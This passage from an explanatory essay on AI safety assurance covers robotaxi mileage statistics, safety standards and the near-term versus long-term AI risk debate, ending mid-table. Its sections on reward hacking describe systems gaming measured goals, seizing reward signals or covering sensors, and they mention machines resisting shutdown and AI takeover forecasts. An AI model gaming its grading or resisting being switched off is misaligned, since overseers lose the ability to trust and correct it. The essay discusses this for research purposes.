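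Business and law also affect the order. SAE International notes that limits on a domain may reflect expected revenue or a company's attitude to risk. Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas, told Texas Public Radio that the companies began in Austin because of the state's permissive rules and the city's friendliness to new technology, then chose other Texas cities for their populations. Where robotaxis operate is therefore only a rough guide to which technical problems their makers have solved.

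### How many miles would be enough

A company that wants to widen its service has to show that its cars are safe, and the most obvious evidence is the distance they have driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show this.

The reasoning is the same as for accident-free hours. If p is the chance of a failure in any one mile, a developer who wants confidence C that the true rate is below p needs e^(−pn), the chance of driving n miles without a failure, to fall to 1 − C. This gives

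n = −ln(1 − C) / p

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, or −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring the death rate of a fleet as safe as human drivers to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die.

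Driverless Future, a blog, argues that researchers should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and its figure is 291 million miles. Waymo's comparison for crashes in general suggests that this figure should be lower. A robotaxi company counts every crash involving one of its vehicles, but the average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a fair benchmark counts each vehicle that crashes. If fatal crashes involved 1.5 vehicles on average, the blog's figure would fall to 194 million miles, which is still in the hundreds of millions.

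The larger mileage estimates are more open to challenge. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes to RAND an estimate that demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers would take 5 billion miles, and to the supplier Mobileye an estimate of 30 billion miles for a 99.9 per cent improvement. It objects that such models rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a test for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not apply to the estimate of 275 million miles, because that formula does not use the bell curve. Kalra and Paddock use the curve only when more than 30 failures are expected.

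How much safer the cars are matters more, because proving a large improvement takes far fewer miles than proving a small one. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would average only 1.3 deaths in 578 million miles. It would have an 87 per cent chance of two or fewer, which would be enough to show that it was safer than human drivers.

Injuries are far more common than deaths. At the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives just under 4 million miles of test driving. Kalra and Paddock treat this as a theoretical minimum, because it assumes a fleet that never injures anyone. They conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety for either deaths or injuries.

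### What the robotaxi record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the areas around San Francisco and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, and gives more weight to the places where its own cars drive most. Its published rates and reductions imply roughly these numbers:

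| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

These counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Injury crashes are down 97 per cent for single-vehicle crashes and 96 per cent for collisions between vehicles at intersections. The reduction is only 48 per cent for rear-end collisions, which make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS article, suggests why. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often.

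The IIHS result matters because Waymo did not produce it. It is based on crash reports from 2021 to 2024, limited to crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is close to the company's own figure. The results varied by city, so a good record in one domain is weak evidence about the next. The overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

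The comparison has other limits. It excludes freeways and has little or no driving in snow, and Waymo could not adjust it for the time of day. The human group represents the drivers now on the road, including drunk and distracted ones, so a careful, sober driver would be a harder standard. The correction for unreported injury crashes is a national estimate, which may not fit each city. Hubbard also reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has no occupants who could be injured. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that open them have fallen by a similar proportion. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how much the empty miles affect the injury comparison.

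Waymo does not claim a reduction in deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a significant result. Its 271.3 million miles are just short of RAND's 275 million, which would be enough only if there were no deaths. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, none of which appears to have been the robotaxi's fault. Two happened in 2025, in San Francisco and Arizona. Two deaths over Waymo's total mileage is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, which is below the national rate, but the 95 per cent upper limit is 2.3, about twice the national rate. Excluding these deaths because others caused them would be unfair unless the human figures also excluded deaths in crashes where the driver was not at fault.

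The national rate is also the wrong benchmark for a city taxi. Kalra and Paddock say that their figure applies to cars that can drive everywhere, and that a more limited system needs to be compared with a different human rate.

### Does a software update erase the record?

Alexander and colleagues listed proof by mileage as an invalid solution, partly because any change to the system would void all the evidence. Waymo changes its software repeatedly and pools the miles from every release, because separating them by release would weaken the statistics. On the SASWG's strict view, most of Waymo's 271.3 million miles are evidence only about earlier versions of its system.

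The objection is much stronger for deaths than for injuries, because a new release can build its own injury record quickly. Waymo drives millions of miles a week. In 4 million miles, human drivers in the same places would have about 15 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, would have about three. A release no better than human drivers would probably stand out within weeks. Ruling out the human rate of serious injuries takes at least 14 million miles, which is still feasible. Ruling out the human rate of deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles, and few releases will stay in use that long.

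Crash data on a new release only become available after the release, so they can't be used to justify it. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether to release, then uses the crash data to check whether its process works. It also uses simulation. In reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its simulated driver avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

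The group's other complaint, that nobody can relate mileage to particular parts of a design, has held up better. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Schools documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025 and announced a recall in December. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations came after the fix, and that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

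A car can pass a school bus illegally many times without injuring anyone, so the fault could persist even with excellent injury figures. Engineers had to check specifically how the cars behaved around school buses to find it, and will have to do so again to show that it is fixed. NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, is separately investigating the school bus violations, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

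Little of this evidence applies to other companies. Tesla claims that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries since mid-2025, but the mileage formula requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of failures. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, so nobody could calculate a crash rate for its competitors. The researchers also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and judge the rest individually, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow.

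### Standards for what mileage leaves out

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other ways to demonstrate safety, and standards bodies were already working on some. The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software error. ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that are working as designed, for example when an undamaged camera fails to recognise a person in unusual clothing. Developers who follow it try to reduce both known hazardous situations and those not yet discovered.

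The development of ISO 21448 partly followed the order of the levels of automation. A preliminary version in 2019 mainly covered Levels 1 and 2, and the full standard, published in June 2022, extended to the higher levels. This order made sense for a standards committee because driver assistance was already on sale and engineers could learn from its failures.

UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in April 2020, started at the other end, with vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists what their safety case must address without prescribing a design or a number of test miles. It also requires developers to keep checking the safety case's claims against what happens on the road. This partly addresses the SASWG's complaint about unstructured evidence. If a safety case claims that the car stops for school buses, each failure to stop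 counts against that claim, however many miles the car has driven. A third edition in 2023 added material on heavy trucks.

The United Nations rules have combined levels with domains. Regulation No. 157 began in 2020 with Level 3 driving at up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the speed limit to 130 but kept the level the same. A separate regulation for advanced Level 2 systems followed only in 2024, so the regulators did not address the levels in ascending order either. The rules for fully driverless vehicles that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 rely on a safety case, as UL 4600 does.

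European research has moved in a similar direction. Hi-Drive, the successor to L3Pilot, began in 2021 and aimed to let automated driving continue without interruption in more conditions, such as tunnels and bad weather.

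## The dispute over near-term and long-term research

Researchers who study the safety of AI in general have mostly sorted their problems into two groups, near-term and long-term, though people who use these labels rarely give dates. The labels now also refer to two camps of researchers, who have spent much of the past decade arguing over which problems deserve attention and money.

### Two lists from 2015

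In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) traces the split to the field's early disappointments. Pioneers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to match human thinking before long. When that didn't happen, most researchers turned to systems that did one job, and some avoided the older ambition for fear of losing respectability. Interest revived after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and several celebrities warned about the dangers of AI.

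Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, who had both led the main association of AI researchers, responded in October 2015 with *Rise of Concerns About AI*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI designs ever more intelligent versions of itself, conflicts with what computer scientists know about the limits of algorithms. They urged their colleagues to focus on five near-term risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, badly instructed machines, awkward handovers between people and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth. As an example of bad instructions, they described a car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and might then drive at 125 miles an hour.

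Dietterich and Horvitz still wanted computer scientists to investigate loss of control, even if the risk was very small and far off. They also said that many stories of uncontrollable superintelligence are variations on the example of the car that takes its orders literally.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) set out a longer agenda the same year. Its short-term and long-term lists share four headings: verification, validity, security and control. Under control, the short-term work includes handing the driving back and forth between a car and a person. The long-term work includes designing a machine that lets people switch it off, although this would stop it from finishing its task. The agenda was the basis for an open letter from Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), which collected over 8,000 signatures. Horvitz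 also co-wrote the letter, so the people who wanted more attention to near-term risks had also endorsed the long-term research.

The argument soon became more hostile. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* that worrying about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes a larger clash in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, published a letter calling on laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and over 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers complained that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harms AI companies were already causing.

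Bristow and colleagues consider the labels "near-term" and "long-term" inaccurate. Bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, while a loss of control might do serious harm within a decade. The labels can also give offence, since "near-term" may suggest that someone is short-sighted and "long-term" sounds like self-praise.

### Four questions behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, make a more thorough objection. They find that writers use the two labels to answer four different questions:

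| Dimension | What "near-term" tends to mean | What "long-term" tends to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further into the future |
| Certainty | Fairly well-understood issues | Uncertain, speculative issues |
| Extremity | Harms of any size | Especially large harms |

Each dimension has many positions between its ends. Writers also switch dimensions within a definition. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. A harm that today's systems will cause in thirty years fits neither definition.

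Prunkl and Whittlestone think this confusion has led researchers to neglect some problems. Even if each dimension had only two values, there would be 16 combinations, and "near-term" and "long-term" describe only two of them. One neglected combination is current capabilities with lasting impacts. For example, biased software might make inequality very hard to reverse, and programs that depend on personal data might permanently change what people expect to keep private. Prunkl and Whittlestone say most of their own research is in this area.

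The labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone believe the two sides really disagreed about whether work on the risk is important and feasible today, which a survey about dates could not settle.

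Prunkl and Whittlestone say "term" can refer to capabilities or to impacts, and they treat certainty and extremity as reasons for choosing a problem. These reasons often conflict, because the most extreme dangers tend to be speculative. Researchers' choices also reflect disagreements about values, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than future people, and about facts, such as how fast AI will improve. They ask researchers to say which dimension they mean, to state the beliefs behind their priorities, and to find out what the other side assumes.

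One objection is that the four dimensions tend to move together, as Prunkl and Whittlestone partly concede. More advanced systems will mostly come later, and their effects are harder to predict. If the dimensions matched perfectly, one label would be enough, so separating them is most useful for problems that are near-term on some dimensions and long-term on others. The impacts scale also needs units. Forty years of unfair lending and a permanent loss of human control are both "long-term", but someone who worries about the second may not be much concerned about the first.

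### Reward hacking on four scales

Russell and his co-authors include reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its measured goal through behaviour nobody intended, in both their short-term and long-term lists of problems. The short-term example is a robot vacuum cleaner that is asked to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The long-term example is sophisticated machines that manipulate or take over their reward signal.

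A third, hypothetical case falls between these two. A bank scores a lending program by the share of loans that customers repay, and the program raises its score by refusing nearly all applicants from poor districts.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner that recycles dirt | Very simple | Immediate | Well understood | Trivial |
| Lending program that refuses poor districts | Current | Build up over decades | Partly understood | Large, but not catastrophic |
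| Machine that seizes its own reward signal | Very advanced | Possibly permanent | Disputed | Possibly extreme |

Reward hacking includes near-term cases, such as the vacuum cleaner, and long-term ones, such as the advanced machine, so neither label fits the whole problem. The lending program fits both labels, because its capabilities are near-term and its impacts are long-term. A funder who classed the whole problem as long-term might refuse to pay for experiments on simple machines, although these are the only cases anyone can test thoroughly, while one who classed it as near-term might stop funding the research once the problem was solved in vacuum cleaners.

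Sceptics have also connected the distant case to present technology. Bostrom imagined a machine that makes paper clips regardless of the consequences. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in another *Communications of the ACM* article, judged that the existing method that best fitted this story was perhaps reinforcement learning, which Google DeepMind had recently used to teach a program to play Atari games.

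### The case for putting present harms first

Critics of long-term research rarely set out their whole argument in one place, but it has roughly this form:

1. AI systems are already harming people.
2. Researchers understand these harms well enough to reduce them.
3. Nobody understands the dangers of much more advanced AI well enough to work on them productively.
4. Money and attention that go to distant dangers are lost to present harms.
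5. Research should therefore put present harms first.

Crawford's evidence of present harm included software that US courts used to assess criminals, which led to harsher sentences for African-Americans. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, made the best-known argument that work on distant risks is unproductive, comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Some critics add that the worst-off people should be helped first, so near-term research would take priority even if a distant danger would affect more people.

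The best reply to Ng's comparison is that people can work productively on a danger without knowing whether or when it will arrive. Russell and his co-authors proposed looking for goals that give a machine no reason to resist being switched off. Researchers can study this in small programs today, and will learn something about such goals even if superintelligence is never built. Ng's comparison is a stronger objection to attempts to predict exactly what an advanced machine would do.

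In practice, putting present harms first also tends to make research reactive, as the University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* points out. Algorithmic bias became widely accepted as a serious problem only after well-publicised mistakes, including racial bias in software that rated prisoners for parole. As AI takes on more important work, waiting for a mistake becomes riskier for society.

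These replies do not refute the first two premises. They support doing both kinds of research. Whether both can be done without loss depends on the fourth premise, which is an empirical question.

### The case for starting early

The argument for work on distant problems also has several steps:

1. There is a non-negligible chance that AI will surpass people at most mental tasks in the foreseeable future.
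2. Such AI could do extreme and irreversible harm.
3. Research could reduce the danger, but might take longer than the warning people get.
4. A modest programme of research costs little compared with the expected harm.
5. Some of this research should therefore start now.

Russell and his co-authors defend the first step by citing confident experts who were wrong. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Russell and his co-authors also compare the research to home insurance, which people buy though their houses will probably never burn down. Many supporters also hold that future lives count as much as present ones. Baum calls it ironic that this principle of equality, which also underlies opposition to racism, leads some of them to treat racial bias in today's software as minor.

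The weak point is the comparison with insurance. Suppose a house worth £300,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is £300, and an owner who couldn't afford to rebuild might sensibly pay somewhat more than that, because the insurer will pay if the house burns. Research makes no such promise. It is more like a sprinkler that nobody has tested, and it is worth buying only if

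cost < Δp × L

where L is the loss and Δp is how much the sprinkler reduces the chance of it. If the sprinkler removes 1 per cent of the risk, it is worth £3 a year.

Supporters of long-term research need to show that a particular project would reduce the danger, even when L is the survival of humanity and almost any Δp seems large enough. Baum describes people who reason that any nonzero probability of such a loss makes it worth attention, but the same reasoning would justify work on every catastrophe anyone can imagine. As Baum notes, advanced AI then has to compete with nuclear war and global warming. Supporters can most easily show that a project would reduce the danger if it produces results they can test along the way.

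### Whether solutions carry over

Much of the dispute would be unnecessary if work on present problems also solved later ones. The argument that it could is that some problems of advanced AI already occur in simpler systems, and that the methods, habits and institutions people develop for these systems will still be in use when advanced systems arrive.

Baum gives three ways that work on near-term AI could also help with long-term AI. First, some technical research is useful at any level of capability. His example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 catalogue that included reward hacking. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term AI, and that people from both camps had praised the paper. Second, professional norms can last, so researchers who learn to care about the social effects of today's AI may keep caring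 as it advances. Third, governments that hire AI experts to write today's rules will have them available for later ones. Baum would replace the old division with one between researchers who develop AI to benefit society and those who develop it for its intellectual interest.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the divide a mistake. They argue that researchers with long-term concerns should care about today's policies and collaborations, which could strongly affect later outcomes, and that those with short-term concerns could use the other camp's work on forecasting and contingencies. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, two people might both want developers to report accidents, one to protect today's patients and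 the other to get early warning of worse failures.

Present harms may also make later catastrophes more likely, according to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022). This gives people who worry about human extinction a reason to reduce those harms, even if no technical method carries over to long-term problems.

The most serious difficulty is that a solution may stop working as systems become more capable. The owner of the vacuum cleaner can reward a clean floor instead of the amount of dirt collected, but a more capable machine could defeat this by covering the sensor that inspects the floor. Verification has a similar problem. Engineers can prove properties of a fixed program, but Russell and his co-authors explain that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a machine that repeatedly rewrites itself from using formal proof in the obvious way to check an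 equally powerful successor. Some researchers trying to build general intelligence also believe that it differs in kind from narrow AI, which would make solutions less likely to carry over.

Some solutions are therefore more likely than others to carry over to stronger systems. A sandbox that limits what a program can reach has some chance of working on stronger programs, and engineers can test it against each new one. A corrected reward for one household task is much less likely to carry over. Institutions last longer than methods, but they last even when they no longer fit, so a badly designed AI regulator could be hard to change. Baum has since pointed out that the United Nations Security Council still has the five permanent members it had after the Second World War because nobody can get agreement to change them.

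### The years in between

Other researchers have looked for common ground in the medium term. *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) defines near-term AI as systems that exist or that developers have a clear path to building, long-term AI as systems with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as everything in between. These definitions don't include dates, so AI can remain near-term for decades. Baum gives the example of the B-52H bomber, which the United States plans to fly through the 2050s. If the Air Force installed today's algorithms in it and never replaced them, they would still be near-term AI thirty years later.

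Baum hypothesizes that both camps have reason to care about some part of the medium term. People who worry about autonomous weapons today, for instance, want to know whether the weapons can distinguish soldiers from civilians. In 2020 Baum thought that near-term systems could not do this adequately and that medium-term ones might. People who worry about superintelligence could care about the same weapons because an arms race might affect who builds superintelligence and how carefully. The alternative is a "dead zone", a period too uncertain to interest one camp and too unimportant to interest the other. A dead zone is more likely if the medium term is long, because AI and the issues around it will have more time to change.

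Baum examines government institutions, cooperation between AI projects, corporate development and the military, and finds some support for the hypothesis, though some points remain unclear. The corporate case depends on whether research towards human-level AI makes money before it reaches that goal. If it does, companies will have a strong financial reason to continue and will be harder to regulate. Baum leaves the computer science to others. He also reasons about what the two camps ought to find important without asking them, so the hypothesis has not been tested against their actual views.

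The Cambridge article recommends studying the next 5 to 15 years because of the Collingridge dilemma. People can't predict the effects of a technology before it is well developed, and once they can see the effects, it is often too late to change them. Five to 15 years might be close enough to predict and distant enough to influence. This reasoning depends on a reasonably steady pace of progress. If AI develops three times as fast as expected, the changes expected over 15 years will happen in five.

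### Whether one concern crowds out another

The claim that distant dangers take attention from present harms can mean several things. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps and questions each. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which distracts from today's harms. They would have to show that the talk caused the investment and that the investment then reduced work on present harms. A simpler explanation is that the success of ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear.

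The most direct evidence concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

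Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then judged whether AI could cause each of a set of existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the later studies, they also judged how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

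Reading about existential risk made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
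| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P value allows for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Most of the changes go in the opposite direction from what critics predict. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which has an adjusted P value just above 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again in their larger third study, where the unadjusted figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A drop as large as 0.42 therefore looks unlikely, at least among Americans, though a small one remains possible. In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms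 as more likely than existential ones.

Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the data support. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce attention to present problems.

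Attitudes can't settle the question of research funding. A person can rate both kinds of risk highly, but an agency has to divide a limited budget between them. The participants were also members of the public who had read five headlines, and their responses may not match those of grant officers who have heard the same warnings for years, or of students choosing a career. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Bristow and colleagues report that many researchers who work on present harms have struggled to attract funding, while some on the other side dispute that there is any imbalance.

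Even complete funding records would be hard to interpret. Suppose annual funding for research on AI risks rises from £10 million to £30 million, and the part for present harms rises from £8 million to £15 million. The share for present harms has fallen from 80 to 50 per cent, but the amount has nearly doubled. Whether research on distant dangers took money from research on present ones depends on what funders would otherwise have done with the extra money. Comparing similar funders that did and did not make extreme risks a priority would give better evidence than either figure.

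### Forecasts that became too slow

In 2016 Etzioni suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention, and assumed that superintelligence was at least that far off. Surveys of AI researchers that Baum collected in 2020 gave median dates spread over many decades. By 2025 some people were talking about a year or two. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who thought humanity had about that long to decide whether to replace itself with machines. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted, more modestly, that a company would claim to have built artificial general intelligence, probably in 2026 or 2027.

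Even recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews its author's mid-January forecasts of the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time, which already looked too cautious by early March. The author had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and later decided that this forecast had failed too, although the case proved less clear than it first seemed.

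Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found, however, that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on most of the benchmarks it examined. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, on which forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. On a test of simple computer tasks, they predicted 60 per cent and the result, as later corrected, was 72.6 per cent. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, they predicted 40 per cent and the result was 40.7 per cent.

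Some people who worry about losing control of AI now expect it within years. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" in the next three years. He is concerned about a form of reward hacking in which models trained to get high scores learn to game the grading, which can raise their scores without helping people. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's scales, he fears an extreme impact soon, from systems not far beyond existing ones.

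Sceptics can accept that AI has improved faster than some forecasters expected and still reject this forecast, because benchmark scores measure what AI can do, not whether it would try to take control. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises the longer argument behind many such warnings, which runs from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. Doubts about these steps compound. If each of the three has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 51 per cent chance, and at 50 per cent each it has a 12.5 per cent chance. El Louadi wrote before the advances of 2026, which bear mostly on the first two steps. Christiano's worry about training may not depend on an intelligence explosion, so sceptics have to answer it separately.

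Shorter forecasts also change which research looks sensible. A ten-year project to build a safeguard needed by 2029 should have started in 2019. Someone who agrees with Christiano therefore has reason to prefer methods that engineers can use on current models within months, the kind of project people used to call near-term. A sceptic who expects human-level AI in 2060 can more easily justify ten years of basic theory.

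## Whether problems stayed where they were placed

The SASWG presented its three horizons in February 2018 and stopped organising its work around them within a year. The evidence on whether the placements held up therefore comes mostly from what engineers, regulators and other researchers have done since.

### From horizons to objectives

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2019) replaced the three horizons with three levels of description. The system level covers what the whole machine should do, seen from outside. The computation level covers a single algorithm and the software and hardware that run it. The architecture level lies between them and covers how the parts fit together, including any monitor of those parts. In a self-driving car, for instance, route planning is a computation, while the maps, sensors and brakes belong to the architecture.

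These levels don't rank problems by difficulty, but the group still began with computation, the level it thought outsiders could most easily comment on. It wrote objectives only for that level and left the chapters on the other two as placeholders, because it wanted comments on one framework before it built all three. The problems in the computation level were not necessarily easy to solve, since they included online learning, which the group had put in its hardest horizon eleven months earlier.

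Three of the 2019 objectives concern systems that adapt after release, either by learning in use or through frequent updates that skip the full engineering process:

1. Inappropriate or unauthorised adaptations should not occur.
2. The algorithm should behave appropriately before, during and after an adaptation.
3. Copies of the same algorithm should have an appropriate amount in common.

The second objective is largely a matter of good engineering. A car can postpone an update until it is parked, with the engine off and nobody inside, or it can run two copies of the algorithm and update one while the other controls the car. The third objective involves a trade-off. If every car in a fleet runs identical software, one hidden fault affects all of them. But if each car learns separately, two cars that look the same may behave differently and confuse the people around them.

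The first objective is the hardest. An update may improve performance in common situations and worsen it in rare ones, which ordinary testing is likely to miss. For online learning, the group listed possible approaches, such as limiting what the learner may explore, having it ask for help, and building a representation of fear into it. The group had called such problems intractable for now in 2018, and it offered these approaches only to show that developers could meet at least part of each objective. It had also suggested in 2018 a separate section for requirements that nobody can yet meet. The 2019 guidance has an appendix of known issues but no such section, so a developer could easily read the first objective as something a competent team can already achieve.

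The group admitted that it had derived its objectives from theory and that nobody had tried them in practice. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2020) filled in the other two levels and moved adaptation from the computation level to the architecture level, "where it is better placed". The group associates the computation level with preventing faults and the architecture level with tolerating them. An engineer who can't guarantee what a learner will do can still build protection around it, so the move fits the group's 2018 view of online learning better than the 2019 arrangement did.

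The next version, from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), followed trials on several projects. Because of those trials, the group clarified one objective, about defining acceptably safe behaviour, and dropped another as unnecessary. It also added material on reinforcement learning and showed how to adjust the objectives to the seriousness of a failure. The group still considered the theoretical case for its objectives much stronger than the practical one, and did not regard them as "proven through use".

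In the fourth version, which followed in February 2024, the group moved its comparisons of the objectives with other guidance, such as UL 4600, to a separate document. According to the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), it did so because it had established confidence in the content. The comparisons show that the group had missed little that others had thought of. But people who write such guidance read much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than completed safety cases would be.

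The University of York, where Alexander works, recommends the 2022 version as complementary reading in its guidance on autonomous systems. The group's web page, the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, describes the third version as a "first step" towards recognised good practice. The programme for the club's 2026 symposium, *SSS26 Programme Draft V45*, states that ways to analyse the safety of AI and autonomous systems still "need to be established".

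### Four ways to leave a horizon

A problem can stop holding up a product in four ways, only one of which solves it. Researchers may solve it by finding a method that works for the problem as originally stated. Users may confine it by restricting where or how they use the system, so that the hard cases don't arise. London's driverless trains are an example, and McDermid and colleagues credit such systems with good safety records. Designers may avoid it by building something else, as robotaxi companies avoided the handover to a human driver by removing the driver. An authority may accept the risk under a new standard of evidence, which sets out what a developer has to show while the underlying question remains open. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes such a case, in which the older car standards are not sufficient for Levels 3 to 5,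 so developers add newer ones that require a structured argument.

Only the first of these is permanent. A confined problem returns when the owner wants to use the system more widely, and an avoided one returns when a customer asks for the missing feature. An accident can show that an accepted standard of evidence was too weak.

The table applies this division to six of the 2018 problems. The last column gives the horizon that the evidence now supports.

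| Problem | Horizon in 2018 | Way out | Horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
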